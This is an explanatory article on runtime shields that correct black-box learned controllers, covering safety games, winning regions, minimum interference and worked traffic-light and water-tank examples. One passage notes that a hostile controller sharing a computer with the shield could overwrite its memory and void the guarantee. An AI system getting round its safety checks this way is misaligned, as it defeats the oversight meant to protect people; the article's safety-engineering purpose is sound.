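# Runtime shields that correct a black-box learned controller without finding its bugs

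## Controllers, plants and the place of a shield between them

A runtime shield sits between a controller and the system it controls. It reads each command and replaces any that would break a stated requirement. Some shields act a step earlier and limit which commands the controller can choose. Engineers use shields mostly around learned controllers, such as a neural network that sets traffic lights or steers a delivery drone. Nobody can predict what such a network will do in every situation, but the shield can work without such predictions because it checks only the commands.

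Researchers who fitted shields to learned traffic-light controllers in 2019 wrote that shields "bypass the need to find bugs", because a shield needs only the outputs of the controller, which can stay a black box, and can correct a wrong command whatever fault produced it. If they are right, an operator could run a controller with unknown faults and still rely on the system as a whole. But somebody still has to write down the requirement and model the system and its surroundings well enough for a computer to work out which commands are dangerous. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the guarantee is always relative to this model, so the shield offers no protection against anything relevant to safety that the model omits.

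### The control loop

Control systems run in a loop. Sensors read the state of the plant, meaning the thing being controlled and its surroundings. The controller turns that reading into a command, the command changes the plant's state, and the loop repeats. At a road junction, the state is the positions and speeds of the cars, and the command sets the lights for the next interval. The state then changes as some cars cross and others arrive.

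*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how adding a protective component changes this loop. The paper uses u_des for the command the controller issues and u_act for the command that reaches the plant. Without protection the two are identical. The protective component computes u_act from the current state and u_des. It is designed first to keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, to keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. The computation does not depend on the controller's internals, so the controller may be a neural network, hand-written code or a human pilot.

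*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for a shield in the control loop. A preemptive shield sits before the controller and gives it a list of safe commands at every step. A post-posed shield sits after the controller, passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The post-posed shield is generally easier to attach because it only overwrites commands. The preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the learning algorithm, but it works smoothly only if the algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden commands.

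### Learned controllers and their faults

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a controller. A training program, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that turns states into commands. The program tries commands, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. It then adjusts the rule to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The finished rule is called a policy.

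Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a switch that decides when a six-rotor drone should cut its thrust and open a parachute. The reward was 0 while the drone stayed inside its permitted zone, −1 for leaving it and −α for opening the parachute. Because these rewards are summed, training trades safety against avoiding use of the parachute. A larger α makes the trained switch less likely to open the parachute.

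Training of this kind does not guarantee safety. The learner has to explore by trying commands whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of those will be harmful. Penalties for unsafe commands help, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that a learner may choose an unsafe command even after it has stopped exploring and follows its best current estimate. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) describe deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, as still vulnerable to occasional catastrophic failures.

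Finding the cause of such a failure is hard because a neural network stores its policy as numerical weights. In ordinary code, a programmer can often trace a wrong command to a line and change it. Two neighboring network layers of 604 and 1,166 nodes, modest by current standards, have more than 700,000 weights between them if every node in one feeds every node in the next. Each command depends on a great many weights, which also affect situations that the network handles well, so a change that fixes one case may make others worse. A fault can also take time to appear, as in the 2019 traffic-light work, where one controller ran well for about half a simulation before its light stuck on red.

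Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the decisions of learned systems "often highly opaque" and observe that people often find the decisions of an automatically constructed shield similarly difficult to interpret. A shield may spare its users the task of understanding the network, but the shield itself can still be hard to understand.

### Specifications and models

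A shield enforces a specification, a precise statement of which sequences of states and commands the system may produce. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives one for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. It requires that the two roads never have green at the same time, that both lights be red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches, and that both be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The specification is short because it covers only what must not go wrong, and leaves out how the real controller may respond to pedestrians, the time of day and the weather.

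All three rules are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one liter. A safety property may also involve time, as in the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. If an infinite sequence violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it already violates the property, and no continuation can repair it.

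A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. No finite stretch of behavior can violate it, because the light might still turn green later. If the requirement includes a deadline, a finite stretch can violate it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of access to a shared resource, where "no user waits forever" is not a safety property but "no user waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" is. A designer can therefore often turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement by adding a deadline, but must choose how long it should be.

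Besides the specification, building a shield requires an abstraction, a simplified model of the plant. For a junction, the abstraction might record only the length of each of the four queues, capping each count at five cars, and omit every car's exact position and speed. For a drone that must not hit buildings, Könighofer and colleagues note that the model can leave out the temperature and even the destination. However, Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction to be conservative, meaning that it never rules out anything dangerous that the real plant can do.

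Many abstractions are Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which each command leads to possible next states with given probabilities. For example, a drone commanded to fly north in a southwest wind might reach the next cell to the north with probability *p* and drift into the cell to the northeast, where there is a building, with probability 1 − *p*.

The shield needs the model because it cannot tell from a rule alone when it is too late to obey it. Suppose a car drives toward a cliff and can brake at a rate of at most 1 unit. By the formula that Hobbs and colleagues derive for this kind of motion, the highest speed from which the car can still stop within distance *d* is √(2*d*). Eight units from the edge, that speed is 4. A car moving at 5 there has broken no rule yet, but no command can keep it from going over. The shield has to intervene before the car reaches such a state, which it can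 do only by calculating ahead.

### Monitors, enforcers, Simplex designs and safety filters

Several other devices watch a controller at run time. The table compares what each would do if the controller of the car near the cliff issued the bad command "accelerate" while there was still room to stop.

| Device | What reaches the car | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | "Accelerate", while an alarm sounds | The car speeds up unless somebody reacts |
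| Enforcer that halts the program | No further command | The car rolls on |
| Simplex design | Commands from a trusted braking controller | The backup keeps control until a switch hands it back, if it ever does |
| Safety filter | The nearest acceleration that leaves room to stop | The controller's next command goes through the same calculation |
| Shield | A permitted command, such as "coast" or "brake" | The controller's next command goes through the same check |

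A monitor depends on someone who can act on its warnings. Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and the instructor radioed three times for a recovery, but the student did not respond. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been on these jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller here was human, but a neural network that does not respond to alarms would have left the aircraft in the same position.

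Enforcers come from computer security. Schneider studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a policy, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Other enforcers suppress or insert actions, or hold them back until the run is known to be safe. Bloem and colleagues argue that none of these methods suits a reactive system, which must respond to each input immediately. A traffic light has to show something at every moment, so the component protecting it cannot stop or wait. Schneider remarks in a footnote that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from termination. That is reasonable when the question is which policies a mechanism can enforce, but the difference clearly matters when the system controls an aircraft.

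Timing is the other difficulty. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, observe that enforcers outside AI usually look only at the sequence of events so far and step in when it would start to violate the specification. In the cliff example, it is too late to brake by then.

The Simplex architecture deals with this by keeping a second controller in reserve. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and cites the Boeing 777. The 777's normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized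 Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the switch predicts the state one time step ahead under u_des. If that state lies in the safe set, u_act = u_des; otherwise u_act = u_b, the backup controller's command.

A backup does not need to be good at the task. The parachute used by Lazarus and colleagues ends the flight, and the system cannot switch back once it opens, so it is important not to switch too soon. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, attribute early switching to cautious estimates of the region from which the backup can recover. They adapt that region to the current situation and keep several backups available. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is under a tenth of the control period.

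Safety filters avoid the jump from one controller to another. They apply to continuous commands, such as a steering angle or a thrust. In each control period, a filter solves a small optimization problem to find the command u that minimizes the distance ‖u − u_des‖ from the desired command while keeping the state in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues cite the smooth, minimal changes that these filters make as one reason runtime assurance has spread. Jäger and colleagues, who favor Simplex designs, warn that filters can produce rapid back-and-forth commands that wear out the machinery, and optimization problems that the computer cannot solve in time. The two views are partly compatible, because the back-and-forth arises near the edge of the safe set, where small fluctuations turn the constraint on and off.

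A shield in the sense of Bloem and colleagues is also designed to change as little as possible, but a program constructs it from the specification and the abstraction by solving a game against the environment. Nobody has to supply a backup controller, and the rules can cover the order of events as well as the present state, such as requiring a red phase between two greens. Other papers use the term more loosely. Hobbs and colleagues use "shield" for a runtime-assurance mechanism that operates during training, Jäger and colleagues write that their Simplex design "shields" a learned controller, and Kim and colleagues extend shields to continuous states and commands. A guarantee for one device called a shield therefore does not automatically hold for another.

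In 2015 Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to verify, including those with purchased components supplied without source code. Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, using shields both during and after training. The traffic-light work of 2019 extended it to performance goals such as short queues. A single command is rarely a clear error under such goals, so the shield has to balance the gain from each correction against the disadvantage of interfering.

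## What it means to treat the controller as a black box

A purchased chip without source code is a simple example of a black box, because its buyer can observe only its inputs and outputs. Bloem and colleagues had such components in mind in 2015, and they defined a shield without referring to the inside of the controller. Their definition requires a single shield that works for every controller it might be attached to, which they call a generic shield.

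### One shield for every controller

Let D stand for the controller, S for the shield and φ for the specification. In the combined system, D∘S, the shield reads both the inputs and the commands of D and issues the final command. In its simplest form, the definition makes S a generic shield if

D∘S satisfies φ for every D.

The engineer builds S without knowing which controller D it will be used with, so the statement must hold for every D. In debugging, by contrast, the engineer starts with a particular D and looks for inputs on which it goes wrong.

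A small example shows how to prove a statement about every controller. It uses two of the rules for the crossing of the highway and the farm road: the roads are never green together, and both are red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches. Let p = 1 when such a vehicle is approaching. The controller commands h for the highway and f for the farm road, where 1 is green and 0 is red, and the shield sends h′ and f′ to the lamps.

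| p | h | f | h′ | f′ | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The shield changes only the four rows that break a rule. When both roads have green and no emergency vehicle is near, a shield could turn either light red, or both; this one keeps the highway green. The formulas h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f define the whole shield, and the circuit has three logic gates and no memory.

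These eight rows cover every possible step. Whether the controller is a simple timer or a neural network with millions of weights, it can only output one of four light settings at each step, while p has one of two values. Every row ends in an allowed setting, so checking all eight proves the claim for every controller. An engineer who found a bug in the controller would learn which rows will come up and when, but the two rules hold without that knowledge because the shield handles every row.

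The formal definition covers only controllers that are finite-state machines, but for safety properties its guarantee also holds for a neural network whose commands come from the same finite list. Every violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, and for each finite sequence of commands there is a finite-state machine that can replay it. A shield that failed behind the network would therefore also fail behind one of the machines that the definition covers.

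The same reasoning covers sabotage, because someone who writes a controller to cause a crash has the same eight rows to choose from as someone who makes an honest mistake. The saboteur can still do harm that the rules permit, such as by holding both lights at red all day. The guarantee also covers only the commands that a hostile controller chooses. If the controller shares a computer with the shield and can overwrite the shield's memory, the proof no longer applies to the running system.

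The full 2015 definition allows a weaker case, in which the designer assumes that the controller already has certain properties, φᵥ, and the shield has to work only for every D that satisfies them. This lets the synthesis program ignore some situations and find a smaller shield, but if the assumption turns out to be false, the shield may behave arbitrarily from that point on. If nobody has verified the controller, checking the assumption requires the kind of verification that the shield was supposed to avoid. None of the 2015 experiments uses such an assumption. The longer 2017 paper by Bettina Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues leaves the option out and requires the shield to be correct for any controller.

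### The five premises of the guarantee

The proof for every controller does not come free of assumptions. It moves them from the controller to the rest of the system, where there are five:

1. Every command reaches the plant through the shield.
2. The harm to be avoided can be stated in terms of what the shield observes.
3. The model covers everything the plant can do.
4. In every state the system reaches, a safe alternative exists.
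5. The shield that runs is the one that the designer specified.

Given these, the argument proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the system is in a state with a safe command, meaning one that leads to another state with a safe command, whatever the plant does. The controller issues a command, and the argument doesn't depend on how it chose that command. The shield passes the command on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes one that is. Because the model covers what the plant can do, the next state is one the synthesis program allowed for, so it also has a safe command and the same reasoning applies.

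A shield can correct only the commands that pass through it. If a junction has a maintenance panel that sets the lamps directly, the shield cannot correct a green light set from there. The shield must also make its corrections in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods, discusses software that watches an AI agent from outside the agent's reasoning and can interrupt it. The survey warns that anyone who transfers that design to a physical system must separately establish that the watcher has the authority to intervene, reacts quickly enough for the hazard, and receives trustworthy observations.

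A shield's observations limit both the rules it can be given and how reliably it can enforce them. The shield in the table receives only p, h and f, none of which represents pedestrians. Its specification therefore cannot include a rule about pedestrians, and the controller may endanger them without breaking any rule. Enforcement also depends on accurate sensors. If the sensor fails to detect an ambulance, p stays at 0 and the shield passes a green light that it should have turned red.

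The premise about the model is easy to satisfy at the junction, because the rules there concern the lights themselves and the synthesis program lets p take any value at any time. Only something like a lamp that sticks on green would break it. The premise is much harder to satisfy when the rule concerns a moving object. A shield for the car near the cliff needs an accurate model of how hard the car can brake. If the road is icy, the car will pass the last point at which it could have stopped while the shield still classifies its speed as safe.

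A safe alternative always exists at the junction, since both lights can be red at any time. Some other systems have no such alternative. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a machine that enters a critical state whenever its output differs from its input. From there, the next input alone decides whether the machine becomes unsafe. A shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to act one step earlier. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), which tests its method on a pacemaker model, therefore defines conditions that a property must meet to be enforceable on a black-box program. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) assumes that each state comes with a set of safe commands. If the model is right and the shield works, the system stays in states that have safe commands, so the assumption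 can fail only at the start, for example if someone switches the shield on in a car that is already moving too fast to stop.

An error in the synthesis program or a damaged memory cell would leave the junction unprotected even though the proof is correct. But the shield is small, which makes it easier to check than the complex design it corrects. Bloem and colleagues suggest certifying the shield, or the procedure that constructs it, instead of that design. Their program can pass the finished shield to a model checker, a tool that searches all the shield's possible behaviors for violations.

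### Two planted bugs at the crossing

The third rule for the crossing requires both lights to be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A truth table cannot enforce this rule because the same row would need two different answers. Green for the farm road is acceptable after both lights have been red, but not straight after green for the highway. The shield therefore needs memory, and three states are enough for the rule itself: H (the highway has green), F (the farm road has green) and B (both have red).

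Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) address the same need in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, for vehicles that must respect limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Checking each of these limits requires comparing the present state with earlier ones. For a property of order *n*, their shields store exactly *n* past states, and Cano et al. prove that this memory is necessary.

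Bloem and colleagues tested a shield for all three rules on a textbook traffic-light controller in which they had planted two bugs. One makes the controller switch green directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car on the farm road leaves at a rare moment. The other makes it turn only the highway red for emergency vehicles, leaving the farm road light unchanged. Both could easily escape testing, the second because the farm road light is usually red anyway.

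The table shows the part of the published run where the bugs matter. In each pair, the first letter is the highway's light and the second is the farm road's, with g for green and r for red.

| Step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| State before the command | B | F | F | F or B | H | H | B | B | B |
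| Controller's command | rg | rg | **gr** | gr | gr | rr | rr | **rg** | rr |
| Shield's command | rg | rg | **rr** | gr | gr | rr | rr | **rr** | rr |

At step 7 the controller jumps from rg to gr, and the shield sends rr instead. The controller repeats gr at step 8. Both lights have now been red for a step, so the command is acceptable and the shield passes it on. At step 12 an emergency vehicle approaches while the farm road is due for green. The controller leaves that light green, and the shield turns it red. The same bug was active at step 1, when another emergency vehicle approached, but the output was correct because the farm road happened to have red.

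The synthesis program produced this shield in a fraction of a second from the three rules alone. The circuit contains nothing about cars, timers or either bug, and it makes both corrections with the same general mechanism, although the bugs have unrelated causes. Both bugs remain in the controller, so the shield has to correct their effects each time they recur. This run only illustrates the method on two bugs the researchers chose, and the claim about all other bugs rests on the proof.

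### Minimum interference

A shield that ignored the controller and always showed red to both roads would also satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, minimum interference, which means the shield should change commands only when it must, and as little as possible. A good controller does many useful things that aren't in the specification, such as coordinating with neighboring lights or keeping queues short, and these are more likely to survive if the shield rarely intervenes.

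The 2017 paper defines the first half of this precisely. A command is wrong if issuing it lets the environment force a violation of φ, even if no rule has been broken yet. The winning region of a safety game, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid violations forever, determines which commands are wrong. The shield's output must be identical to the controller's until the controller issues a wrong command. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) keeps both requirements, correctness and minimal intervention, for black-box systems that run in continuous time, and adds that an enforcer cannot take back an output it has released.

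"As little as possible" is harder to define after an error. For continuous commands, the shield can choose the safe command nearest to the controller's, as a safety filter does. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* takes this approach. Traffic light signals have no such measure of distance, and a correction that looks small now can make further corrections necessary later.

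Treating the controller as a black box makes this difficult. At step 7 the farm road had green and the controller issued a forbidden command. A correct controller could have issued either rg or rr. With access to the controller's internal state, an engineer might work out which of the two it should have been. A shield that observes only commands cannot tell, but it still needs a starting point for checking the next command. If it assumed that the command should have been rg, which keeps the farm road green, it would treat gr at step 8 as another forbidden change and interfere again.

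Bloem and colleagues solve this with an approach they describe as "innocent until proved guilty". The shield tracks every state that a correct command could have led to, which is why the table shows "F or B" at step 8. The next command usually narrows the set. Here gr is acceptable from B but not from F, so the shield infers that the earlier command should have been rr and continues from H. It counts a second error only if a command is unacceptable from all the states it is tracking. For example, if step 8 had brought another emergency vehicle and green for the farm road, that command would have been wrong from both F and B.

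Minimum interference makes the controller's unlisted qualities more likely to survive, but does not guarantee that they will. The 2017 paper gives the example of an arbiter, a component that grants access to shared resources. A safety rule requires that certain requests lead to exactly one grant, but the arbiter repeatedly grants two resources at once, and the shield removes the grant for resource 1 each time. Each correction is as small as possible, but resource 1 is never available again, although the arbiter without a shield would have granted it infinitely often. The paper extends the synthesis method to preserve such liveness properties, but the designer has to list them first.

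### How long a correction lasts

Bloem and colleagues define a k-stabilizing shield as one that may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after a wrong command, counting the step of the error. The crossing has a 1-stabilizing shield, which may interfere only at the step of the violation. At step 7, sending rg would have been as safe as sending rr, but the controller's next gr would then have required a second correction, so a 1-stabilizing shield has to send rr.

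The 2015 method assumes that errors are rare. If a second error occurs while the shield is still recovering from the first, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode. In this mode it still enforces every rule but is no longer designed to follow the controller, and may ignore the controller's outputs from then on. A 1-stabilizing shield never enters this mode because its recovery ends immediately.

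Treating the controller as a black box gives no reason to assume that its errors are rare. A neural network in an unfamiliar situation may well issue many wrong commands in a row, and a shield with a fail-safe mode could then shut out a controller that works well the rest of the time. *DCSYNTH* (2017) objects that shields of this kind do not suit bursts of errors. The 2017 paper offers a version without the fail-safe mode, which keeps recovering however often errors occur. Leaving the mode out raised the longest synthesis time for a k-stabilizing shield from 242 to 325 seconds on rules for a bus arbiter, and the paper concludes that the time saved by keeping the mode did not justify losing the ability to recover. The increase can be much larger for other rules. For one common pattern with a deadline of 12 steps, synthesis took 168 seconds instead of 5.4, and the circuit grew from 2,901 gates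 to 49,840.

Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, describe an earlier "burst-error" shield that has no limit k and instead minimizes the deviation at each step. They generalize it to a shield that minimizes the total deviation over the next H steps, averaged over all possible inputs. The earlier design is the case H = 0. Minimizing an average is sensible for everyday performance, but it doesn't limit how long an interruption can last, so they also compute the greatest number of consecutive deviations that can occur, which is infinite for some shields.

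Tracking several states at once makes synthesis slower. A specification with r states has up to 2ʳ sets of states to track, and without assumptions about the controller, the worst-case time for the 2015 method grows as k²·2²ʳ·r². This formula does not include the controller's size, so under the same rules, a network with a billion weights is no harder to shield than a timer. Bloem and colleagues tried nine combinations of rules for the bus arbiter on an ordinary laptop processor. Six of them, with between 3 and 18 states, took from 0.1 to 242 seconds. The other three had not finished after an hour.

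### When the controller and the shield fall out of step

The number of changed commands can understate the effect of a correction. A bus arbiter decides which part of a chip may use a set of shared wires next. Under one of its rules, once a burst of four transfers begins, no other access may start until the burst ends. A transfer counts only in a step when the receiving side is ready. Bloem and colleagues planted a bug that made the arbiter count the first step even if the receiving side was not ready.

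In the test, a burst began at step 3 while the receiving side was not ready. The arbiter's count therefore ran one step ahead, and at step 7 it started a new burst too early. The shield blocked that burst, but the arbiter received no signal that it had. For steps 8 to 10 the arbiter waited for the blocked burst to end, while the shield was idle and would have allowed a new one. The arbiter and the shield were in matching states again from step 11. By the official measure the shield interfered for a single step, but the system lost a whole burst and the time reserved for it.

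A preemptive shield avoids this problem because it lists the safe commands before the choice is made and never has to overwrite one. The 2017 paper uses such a shield for a human operator who plans the route of a surveillance drone. The operator is as much a black box as a neural network. In one simulated situation, the drone had spent two time steps in a restricted zone, the longest stay that the rules allow. Four waypoints were within reach, and the shield disabled the two inside the zone. The display also showed the operator the reason, drawn from a smallest set of rules sufficient to make the choice unsafe. Because the operator picks from the list, the shield always receives the intended command.

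Under some specifications, there is no limit on how long a shield that overwrites commands may have to keep interfering. Suppose a vehicle may start in either of two lanes but must never change lanes afterwards, and the controller's first command is faulty and names both lanes. The shield picks the left lane. If the controller then commands the right lane at every later step, the shield must overrule every command, even though a correct controller might have issued each of them. If the shield had picked the right lane, the same problem would arise with a controller that kept commanding the left. Bloem and colleagues construct a specification of this form with two output signals, for which a single error can lead to endless deviation, so no k-stabilizing shield exists for any finite k.

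This also explains the three unfinished runs. The 2015 program started with k = 1 and raised k whenever it found no shield, but it could not determine whether a larger k would help. The 2015 paper attributed the timeouts to the large number of states and signals. A 2017 follow-up showed that no k-stabilizing shield exists for these three combinations of rules, so the search could never have succeeded.

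Some of the same researchers proposed admissible shields for such cases in 2016, and the 2017 paper also covers these shields. Where a limit on recovery time exists, an admissible shield achieves the smallest one, whatever the controller does. Elsewhere, recovery depends on the controller's cooperation, and the shield chooses the correction that allows the quickest recovery for at least some possible future behavior of the controller. Synthesis with a fail-safe mode took 45, 98 and 432 seconds for the three combinations that the earlier program could not handle.

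An admissible shield still enforces the specification for every controller, because it relies on the controller's cooperation only for recovery. In the lane example, a hostile controller can make the shield overrule its commands forever, but it cannot cause a violation. A merely faulty controller may soon issue a command that fits the lane the shield has chosen, after which it can drive without further correction. The 2017 experiments measured synthesis time and circuit size, so they do not show how often a learned controller would cooperate in this way.

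## How a shield is computed from a model and a specification

A shield for the car near the cliff has to act while braking can still prevent a fall, often long before the car reaches the edge. How far ahead the shield must look depends on the system being controlled, and Könighofer and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that designers may not know this time span in advance.

The synthesis program works backward from the violations, one step at a time, until another step would change nothing. The result holds for any length of time, so nobody has to choose a time span. The program usually does this work before the system starts running, so at run time the shield only has to look up which commands are safe in the current state.

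### The safety game

The program treats control as a game between two players. The system player chooses the commands, and the environment player decides everything the commands leave open, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. The system player wins if no unsafe state ever occurs. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that a winning strategy works in any weather, including the worst.

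Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two automata, which are diagrams of finitely many states and the transitions between them. The first automaton represents the specification. It stores as much of the past as the rules require and moves to an error state when something breaks a rule. For example, one rule forbids a robot to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The automaton for this rule counts the consecutive steps the robot has spent on the bomb and moves to the error state on the third. The second automaton is the abstraction, which describes what the plant can do next.

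A state of the game is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the specification automaton and m is a state of the abstraction. The game is therefore the product of the two automata, so if one has 6 states and the other 100, there are up to 600 pairs. A pair is safe if q is not the error state. It also counts as safe if the plant has done something that the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work for plants that fit the model.

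### The winning region

Let F be the set of safe game states, and let T(s, a) be the set of states that can follow when the system issues command a in state s. The algorithm starts with W₀ = F and repeats one operation:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : for some command a, every state in T(s, a) lies in Wᵢ}.

Each round removes the states from which the environment can force an exit from the current set, whatever command the system issues. W₁ contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least one step, W₂ those from which it can stay safe for at least two, and so on. There are finitely many states, so eventually a round removes nothing, and the remaining set is the winning region W. From every state in W, some command is certain to lead to a state in W, so the system can stay safe forever.

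The shield's rule follows directly: a command a is allowed in state s if every state in T(s, a) lies in W.

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) describe the same computation starting from the unsafe states and adding every state from which the environment can force the system into the set. In their example of a drone in a southwest wind, flying north or east from a cell next to a building can end in a collision, so the algorithm marks that cell as dangerous even though it is open air. In the next round, it marks the cells from which the wind can force the drone into a dangerous cell.

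If the algorithm removes the starting state, no shield can guarantee the specification from that state. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements where possible.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Between 1 and 2 liters enter per second when the inflow valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liters leave per second whether it is open or closed. The controller opens and closes the valve and is meant to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody has modeled, so the controller has to learn it.

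The specification has four rules, written in a notation where G means "always" and X means "in the next second":

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The last two limit wear on the valve by requiring each new setting to last at least three seconds.

Suppose the level is always a whole number of liters, so the permitted range is 1 to 99. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 liters enter every second and none leave, so the level rises by 6. From 93 it reaches 99, which is permitted, but from 94 it reaches 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93.

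Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which no water enters and up to 3 liters can leave. A tank at level 4 falls to 1 at worst, but a tank at level 3 can run dry. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level is at least 4. This is always safe when the level is low, because with the valve open at least as much water enters as leaves.

The same reasoning gives a limit for every stage of the waiting period:

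| Seconds the setting must still last | Highest safe level, valve open | Lowest safe level, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (switching now) | 93 | 4 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 0 | 99 | 1 |

The algorithm finds these limits from the bottom row upward. At the top of the tank, the first round removes levels 98 and 99 wherever the valve must stay open for at least another second. The second round removes levels 96 and 97 where it must stay open for another two seconds. The state with the valve closed at level 94 remains in the winning region because the valve can stay closed, but the command "open" is no longer allowed there.

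The game in the paper has 602 states, most of them winning. There are about six states per liter because the rules depend on whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds.

A longer waiting period would make the shield stricter. If each setting had to last 50 seconds, opening the valve could add 100 liters, so opening it would not be safe at any level. If the valve stayed closed, the tank could run dry. The winning region would then be empty, so no shield would exist.

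### Preemptive and post-posed shields

Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region and differ only in the last step of the construction. A preemptive shield outputs the whole set of allowed commands. A post-posed shield outputs a single command, and if it rejects the controller's command, it sends a replacement fixed during synthesis. The tank has only two commands, so the replacement is always the other one. In a plant with more commands, the choice of replacement affects performance but not safety.

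After a correction, the shield updates its state with the command it sent, not the one it rejected. This is simpler than the method used by the 2015 shields, which track every state that a correct command could have led to. A policy that maps the plant's current state to a command can continue from that state, so the shield does not have to infer which command the controller should have sent. A controller with its own memory may still get out of sync, as the bus arbiter did.

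A controller can also submit a ranked list of commands. The shield then sends the highest-ranked safe command, and chooses one itself only if none on the list is safe. This preserves more of what the controller has learned than a fixed replacement does.

Only a post-posed shield fits a finished controller that was not designed for shielding. Such a controller reads the plant's state and issues one command. It has no input for a list of safe commands and no way to choose again if its first choice is not on the list. Some training methods, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden commands, but an engineer has to choose such a version before training. An engineer who can see the network's scores for all commands can use them as a ranking, but a black box does not give that access.

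When a post-posed shield is active during training, the training program can either penalize a rejected command or credit it with the reward that the replacement command earned. Either way, the trained controller may still issue unsafe commands, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields, on the condition that the abstraction covers everything the plant does.

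The first is correctness, which means that every sequence of states and commands that the plant, controller and shield can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always has at least one command to offer. The proof uses the same step-by-step argument as before, with W as the set of states that have a safe command.

The second is minimum interference. Suppose the shield forbids command a in state s. Then a could lead to a state outside W, from which the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps. The proof constructs a plant that makes each move the abstraction permits with positive probability and is consistent with the model and everything observed so far. After command a, this plant would violate the specification with positive probability, whatever the controller did next. So a shield that allowed a could not guarantee safety for every plant that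 fits the model.

A shield minimizes interference only relative to its model, so it can be stricter than the real plant requires. Suppose a real tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 liters per second and its outflow never drops below 0.5. Opening the valve at level 94 would then raise the level to 97 at most, but a shield computed from the original figures would still forbid it. Even in a tank that matches those figures, an overflow from level 94 requires three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow, which may be very rare. Some shields allow such risks if their probability stays below a chosen threshold.

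Researchers call a shield with this property maximally permissive. Cano and colleagues define the term for strategies that assign a set of permitted commands to each history of the game. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it allows every sequence of states that any other winning strategy allows. For a safety property, a strategy is maximally permissive if it permits exactly the commands that keep the system in W.

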